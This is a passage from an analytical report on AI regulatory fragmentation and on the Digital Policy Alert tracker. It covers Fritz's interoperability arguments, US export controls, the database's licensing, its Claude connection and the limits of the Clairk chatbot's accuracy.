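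This may not make Fritz's problem worse. In 2022 Evenett and Fritz defined regulatory heterogeneity to include some countries lacking a law that others widely regard as necessary. By that definition, which is based on how much rules differ and not on how much they cost, an American repeal increases the risk of fragmentation. Yet a firm that sells in both the US and Europe has fewer rules to follow than before, and can often use its European version everywhere.

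### The case for letting rules differ

Katrin Kuhlmann, a speaker at the DPA's 2023 session, defended fragmentation. According to Digital Watch, she saw it as a sign that countries were engaging with new technology. She thought it helped to try several legal systems, because one that looks perfect today may be obsolete tomorrow. She pointed to New Zealand, which consults indigenous communities about changes to digital rules, and to Singapore, which lets firms test products under a regulator's supervision. She also worried that dominant players would use trade agreements to push their own models on everyone else.

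A similar idea in political science is experimentalist governance, in which authorities pursue a broad common goal in different ways, compare the results and revise their rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that this describes the AI Act's likely influence abroad better than the "Brussels effect", the idea that the rest of the world adopts EU rules because the EU's market is so large. If so, the early 2020s were a bad time to make AI rules uniform, because nobody yet knew which ones worked.

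Fritz accepts much of this. Giardini and Fritz call divergence "an opportunity for governments" and, in their ProMarket article, recommend borrowing Brazil's precise list of information that firms must disclose and South Korea's procedure for requesting it. He replies that governments can learn from each other only if they can compare their rules in a common language, which the coding provides. He also thinks they should act early, before separate systems become entrenched as they did for data transfers. This is a reasonable answer to Kuhlmann, and their positions are close, since she also favours interoperability and mutual recognition.

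Lancieri and colleagues raise a harder problem by arguing that governments may want fragmentation. A state can write rules that hinder foreign products and favour its own industry, and may even accept worse AI models at home if that improves its position against rivals. They predict a mixture of fragmentation and occasional cooperation. Fritz and Giardini describe fragmentation as "unintended" and preventable through better information and coordination, but comparing rulebooks will not stop a government that splits the market on purpose. They acknowledge that countries have competing interests, but do not explain how to achieve interoperability despite them.

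Their example of a working bridge avoids the difficulty. Singapore's media regulator and the US standards institute, NIST, produced a "crosswalk" that matches parts of Singapore's AI testing framework to parts of NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Companies use both frameworks voluntarily, so neither government had to give anything up. Getting the EU to accept a Chinese safety assessment in place of its own would be much harder.

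Governments have continued to agree on principles. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* reports that 49 governments outside the G7 support the group's Hiroshima process, which has a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but it still finds worrying gaps. The DPA's own monitoring for September 2026 fits Fritz's description well. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that 20 governments and the EU adopted a joint call for control of frontier AI models. That month, Italy issued its own decree on liability under the AI Act, and China released a third version of its AI safety framework.

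### From diverging rules to dependence on the United States

Fritz's statements in 2025 moved towards power politics. In January, Evenett, Fritz and Giardini predicted in *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside* (2025) that the incoming Trump administration would keep restricting China's access to American AI while loosening rules at home. They expected American states to fill the gap, since 45 states had considered nearly 700 AI bills and enacted 113 in 2024 alone. This is the fragmentation argument applied within one country, and they thought businesses facing differing state laws would press Congress for a single federal standard. The University of Turku has since described an escalating conflict between the states and the federal government over AI.

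By August, Fritz was more worried about who supplies the technology. IMD's *From consumers to code* (2025), which he wrote with Evenett and Michael Wade, a professor of strategy, was a response to a White House plan to export a full American "stack" of AI, from chips to applications. The three noted that a country could license an American model and still apply its own law to it, so different rules did not have to close the market. A Canadian bank, for example, could use an American model to assess loan applications under Canadian rules. But they feared that Washington might make countries with EU-style rules wait longer or pay more, or cut off their access with "a flick of a switch".

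Something close to this happened ten months later. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the cutoff strengthened other governments' desire to control the AI they use. The cutoff supports the 2025 warning much better than the 2024 one, because foreign customers lost access through a decision in the exporting country, and linking their own rules to America's would not have prevented it.

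The August article advised countries to build their own AI industries, including chip manufacturing, and to form alliances that could demand assurances from Washington. It also called for universal standards, such as a label that describes an AI system's risks, like a nutrition label on food. This is compatible with Fritz's rejection of a global rulebook, since a shared label would cover far less than a global law.

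The industrial advice is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. In 2022 Evenett and Fritz warned of subsidy races, most of all in semiconductors, and a country that wants its own chip factories will almost certainly have to subsidise them. Fritz had two co-authors in August 2025, so the shift may not be entirely his. He does not appear to have published a revised version of the interoperability argument in 2026.

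## Who can use the database, and who does?

Readers who doubt Fritz's conclusions can check the records, because the DPA lets anyone search, filter and download its database for free. The terms for fetching records with a computer program are less clear. It is hard to tell who uses the database, because the DPA says international organisations and regulators do so regularly but does not name them.

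### Searching, downloading and subscribing

Visitors can filter the tracker by jurisdiction, policy area, economic activity, branch of government, type of event and level of implementation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide. For New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, Digital Policy Alert lists 18 events on eight policy changes. Four of the changes come from international bodies such as UNESCO. The other four are French measures, including a ban on TikTok that the interior minister ordered on 15 May 2024, during unrest. The latest event on that record came eight days later, when France's highest administrative court refused to suspend the ban.

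Digital Policy Alert also lets visitors save its charts as Excel or CSV files. The files hold only counts, such as the number of policy changes per country, so a researcher who wants to study the laws needs the full dataset. Maria Buza and Sherif Taha, who write for the DPA, say anyone can filter the dataset and download it from the tracker. The team revises old entries, as it did with the start dates of the AI Act, so a researcher should keep the downloaded file and note its date.

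The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists all the tracker's content under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence. That licence lets anyone copy, republish and adapt the material, even for profit, if they credit the source and say what they changed. The DPA does not run the directory, so anyone who plans to republish a large part of the database should check the DPA's own terms first.

People who only want to hear about new rules can sign up for free emails from Digital Policy Alert. Subscribers choose which countries, policy areas, policy instruments and economic activities to follow, and whether to receive updates immediately, daily or weekly. They can also ask for notice of upcoming events a week or a month ahead, which helps a company that wants to comment before a consultation closes.

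The threads suit readers new to a subject, and the Digital Digests suit readers new to a country. The team invites readers to email about topics that don't have a thread yet.

### What does automated access cost?

An application programming interface, or API, lets a program request records directly, so that a researcher's copy stays current without anyone downloading a new file. Digital Policy Alert advertises the data on offer, from AI rules to court rulings, but gives no price. The St.Gallen Endowment has published terms for the same kind of service at its sister project, and those are commercial. Global Trade Alert's *Commercial and Distribution Licensing Framework* (2026) sets out three licences:

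- Internal use. An organisation's staff may analyse the data and refer to it in occasional work for clients, but may not pass on the raw records. The price depends on how much data they need and how many of them use it.
- Derived commercial use. A company may use the data to produce something of its own, such as a risk score, if its customers cannot see the records. The price depends partly on how badly the product would suffer without the data.
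- Redistribution. Customers may see the records themselves, for example in a dashboard or a chatbot. The company pays a base fee and a further fee that rises with the number of outside users.

Public-benefit research bodies can ask for easier terms, but non-profit status alone does not entitle them to a discount on redistribution.

These terms do not cover the DPA, which may be more generous, but researchers can use them to work out what to ask before building a project on its API. Suppose a university team downloads the records to measure how long AI bills take to become law, then posts the data so that others can check the result. The Creative Commons licence allows this. If the DPA's API had terms like GTA's, a team that fetched the same records through it would need a redistribution licence to post them. For a single study, the download is enough and probably safer. The API would be more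 useful to people running a public website that follows AI bills every day, though they would also have more reason to worry about its price.

In early 2026 the DPA also connected its database to Claude, an AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an assistant to outside data. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and Claude searches the records and writes an answer with references. Digital Policy Alert gave the example of a request for a one-page infographic on AI regulation around the world. The connection was free during a trial period, and paid subscriptions were due to start in April. In November, Buza and Taha still listed it among the DPA's tools but gave no price.

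Both databases are advertised as giving "verified, source-cited answers" through Claude. Analysts have reviewed the records, but nobody reviews the answer before the user reads it. In one of its own examples, Global Trade Alert (2026) asked how active trade defence investigations against China had been over three years. The answer counted 426 measures since 2023 and highlighted a doubling from 85 in 2023 to 173 in 2024. That leaves 168 for all of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, so the growth had apparently stopped. Every number may be correct, but a reader who remembers the doubling will misunderstand the trend.

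### Clairk and the text of the rules

A tracker entry has a summary of a law and a link to the official document, which readers must work through alone. The DPA team built Clairk, a set of tools for reading legal texts, to help them. According to the St.Gallen Endowment, the team planned the first version for early 2024 as a guide to AI rules. It later added other subjects, such as privacy and trade agreements.

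Lawyers will probably find Clairk's comparison tool the most useful part. It puts two texts side by side, matches corresponding provisions and highlights the differences. The Internet Society Singapore Chapter's *Navigating Fragmented AI Rules* (2026) describes a talk in which Giardini used it to compare the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act with the final law. The tracker separately records when the EU's institutions reached their deal on the Act.

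Digital Policy Alert's *Clairk Inbox* offers a feed of new tracker entries that colleagues can share and discuss. It works much like the email notifications, but for a team, and includes reminders and notes. Digital Policy Alert says the intended users include journalists and people who advise clients.

Clairk is only partly free, though Digital Policy Alert calls it a "free suite". The Singapore chapter labels it "Premium Analytics" and gives Giardini as the contact for a trial. On an older version of the site, Digital Policy Alert's *Explore Clairk's document collection* offers 12 documents to everyone and another 785 "premium" documents to registered users. The premium documents include UNESCO's recommendation on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety. Both are free to read elsewhere, so the benefit of registering is being able to search and compare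 them in one place.

Clairk also has a chatbot that answers questions, such as what AI developers must disclose or whether a law sorts AI systems by risk, and links to the original text. Digital Policy Alert's *Clairk Chat BETA* promises "top-tier accuracy through a custom large language model" but also warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. The DPA does not support the accuracy claim with a test result. A proper test would compare the chatbot's answers to a few hundred questions with lawyers' answers, and would include questions about rules that the law does not contain.

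The links partly substitute for such a test. Readers can use them to catch an answer that misstates a provision, but not one that leaves a provision out. If a law has five disclosure duties and the chatbot lists four, readers who follow the links will find that all four are correct and still miss the fifth.

Language adds another risk. Users can ask questions in their own language, but the chatbot relies on machine translations of English text, so a German who asks about Brazil's AI bill could get a German translation of an English translation of the Portuguese. In legal texts, a great deal can depend on whether a firm "must" or "should" do something, which is a reason to read the original before acting on the answer.

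### How records become a monthly article

Every month, DPA staff turn the newest records into a roundup for the American publication Tech Policy Press. The July 2025 edition described the series as a way to inform US decision-makers about the other G20 countries. The series has since expanded beyond the G20. The October 2026 edition, for example, includes a draft data security law from Vietnam.

The roundup has four parts: content moderation, AI, competition and data governance. For AI in October 2026, Buza and Taha picked out these developments:

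- The European Commission consulted on the procedures it will use to enforce the AI Act.
- Italy named its national authorities under the Act.
- The EU and Canada issued a joint statement on AI safety and governance.
- China consulted on adding 23 AI technologies to its export controls.
- Japan set up a council to promote AI and digital reform.

This gives a busy reader the month's main events, but the authors use their own judgement to select them, so any counts based on it would be unreliable.

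AI news also appears in the other parts. In October, the competition part included Türkiye's interim measures on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results. In September, Buza and Yönt Gökcen put the EU's proposed KIDS Act under content moderation, although it would regulate chatbots that children can use. Providers would have to assess the risks to children before launch and avoid designs that simulate human relationships in ways likely to make a child emotionally dependent. By default, a chatbot could not keep a child's conversations for later use.

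The KIDS Act also shows how a reader can get from the article to the law. Buza and Yönt Gökcen linked the proposal's name to one policy change in the DPA, number 21490, and the words "safety-by-design requirements" to another, number 21493. So the analysts had split the proposal into at least two records, as they did with Brazil's AI bill. Buza and Yönt Gökcen promise that each entry they link to carries the official government source, in this case the Commission's. A reader who wants to know exactly what the chatbot rules require can therefore reach the Commission's text in two clicks.

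In October, the links led to single events instead. A reader who follows one of those links months later should also look up the whole policy change, because a later event may have altered the draft or ended it.

### Who uses it?

Digital Policy Alert describes its evidence on its About page as "regularly used by international organisations, domestic regulators and corporate decision makers". An independent study that analysed the dataset would be good evidence for this, because the researchers would have to explain which records they used and how. A government report that cited one record would show only that an official had found a fact there. A talk by the DPA's staff shows that the hosts were interested in the subject, but not that they used the database.

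Much of the public evidence of the database's use is about talks and publicity. The Internet Society's Singapore chapter hosted Giardini in May 2026. ProMarket's author biography, *Tommaso Giardini*, mentions presentations for the World Trade Organization and the United Nations, and coverage in Politico and Bloomberg. It does not identify any decision or report in which these organizations used the data.

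Other organisations with no obvious stake in the DPA mildly endorse the tracker. TSPA's entry, *Digital Policy Alert’s Activity Tracker*, appears in a list of resources for people who moderate online platforms, and Civic Tech Field Guide has a similar entry. Both entries describe the tracker but do not analyse its data.

Global Trade Alert, the DPA's sister project, lists Samsung, Boston Consulting Group and the International Monetary Fund as organisations that trust its trade data. The list does not show whether they also use the DPA, which the same Endowment runs.

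The Swiss economics ministry's aid arm helps fund the database, but this doesn't show that regulators consult the records before writing rules. Fritz, Giardini and their colleagues analyse the data in detail in their studies and roundups, but these are the DPA's own work.

The DPA gives an official source for every law it records, but no evidence for its claim of regular use. The claim may well be true. An official who checks the tracker before a negotiation leaves no public trace, and an analyst at a bank has no reason to publish what she downloads. A linked list of outside reports that use the data would let readers check the claim.
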